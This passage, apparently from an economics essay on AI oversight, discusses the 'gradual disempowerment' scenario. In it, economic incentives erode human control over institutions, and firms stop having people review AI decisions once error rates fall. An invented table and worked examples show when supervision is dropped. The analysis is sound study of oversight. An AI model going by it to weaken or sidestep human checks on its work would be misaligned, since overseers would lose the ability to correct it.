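### Losing control without a failure

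Human control might also erode without any company making an obvious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary incentives could remove human influence over the economy, culture and government, even if AI improves only in small steps and no system turns against its owners. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, the incentive to serve people weakens.

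Suppose an insurer removes its human reviewers when its AI reaches 99.9% accuracy, and its rivals do the same. Customers start using AI to file their claims, and the regulator uses AI to read the insurers' reports. Each decision saves money and none causes a scandal. Twenty years later, few people understand how insurers decide claims, and voters who want to change the rules rely on advice from similar AI systems.

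The argument matters for stability because courts, legislators and customers largely determine φ, the share of a loss that a company bears. If their influence weakens, φ may fall, and companies will then drop checks even though the AI makes as many mistakes as before. A liability rule that keeps supervision profitable today will therefore last only while the public has the power to maintain it.

This doesn't mean companies should keep every reviewer. An employee who clicks "approve" all day gives the public no influence over insurers, but a well-informed regulator could have a great deal of influence without approving any claims. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to institutions, which go far beyond having a person review AI decisions.

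*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Catalini and colleagues make a similar assumption about computing power. The pauses of 2026 show that laboratories can interrupt their own progress when something alarms them. But the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe may contain no alarming event, so the pauses offer only limited reassurance.

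### Where supervision would last

The different answers are easier to reconcile once we stop treating AI work as a single market. A company's decision to keep a check depends on the size of the loss, its own share of that loss, the price of the check and the number of errors it catches. The figures below are invented, and assume that repairing an error costs 5% of the total loss:

| Work | Total loss, and firm's share | Cost of a check, and errors caught | Accuracy at which the firm stops checking | Accuracy at which society would stop |
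|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free advice to the public | $1,000, 5% | $1, 80% | Never checks | 99.87% |
| Code that has passed its tests | $2,000, 100% | $30, 50% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Claim for a dented door | $1,000, 30% | $6, 80% | 97% | 99.2% |
| Plan for a new product | $10 million, 100% | $20,000, 20% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Serious injury claim | $200,000, 80% | $300, 80% | 99.75% | 99.8% |

The larger the gap between the last two columns, the more the law has to correct. The gap is largest for free advice, where the company bears almost none of the harm. There is no gap for code and product plans, because the company bears the whole loss and so already has the right incentive.

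If the error rate starts at 5% and halves every year, the insurer stops reviewing door claims in less than a year and injury claims after a little over four years. None of these companies would still be checking decisions after five years. Larger decisions could offset the falling error rate. If the insurer gives its AI claims twice as large every year, the value of a check stays roughly constant. The insurer will then always supervise some claims, but its AI will eventually handle each kind without review.

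Where a human task falls among the other tasks also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps that people can do alone or with AI, or that companies can automate in unbroken chains. They find that AI-run steps tend to occur together, and that a step is more likely to be automated if its neighbours are.

Suppose an insurer uses AI to read each claim and write to the driver, but has a person estimate the damage in between. Her estimates are worth $4 more than the AI's, but passing the file to her and back costs $3 each way, so the insurer loses $2 per claim by using her. If a person still wrote the letter, the file would pass from AI to human once whether she or the AI made the estimate, and using her would gain the insurer the full $4. Automating the letter therefore gives the insurer a reason to automate her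 job too, although her work is as good as before.

Human checks in the middle of a process are therefore vulnerable even where people outperform the machine. Human involvement is likely to last longest at the start, where someone has to decide what the AI should do, and at the end, where someone has to accept the result before it reaches a customer. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to adopt a similar structure, which they call a "sandwich", in which people set the aims, machines do the work, and people verify the results and answer for them.
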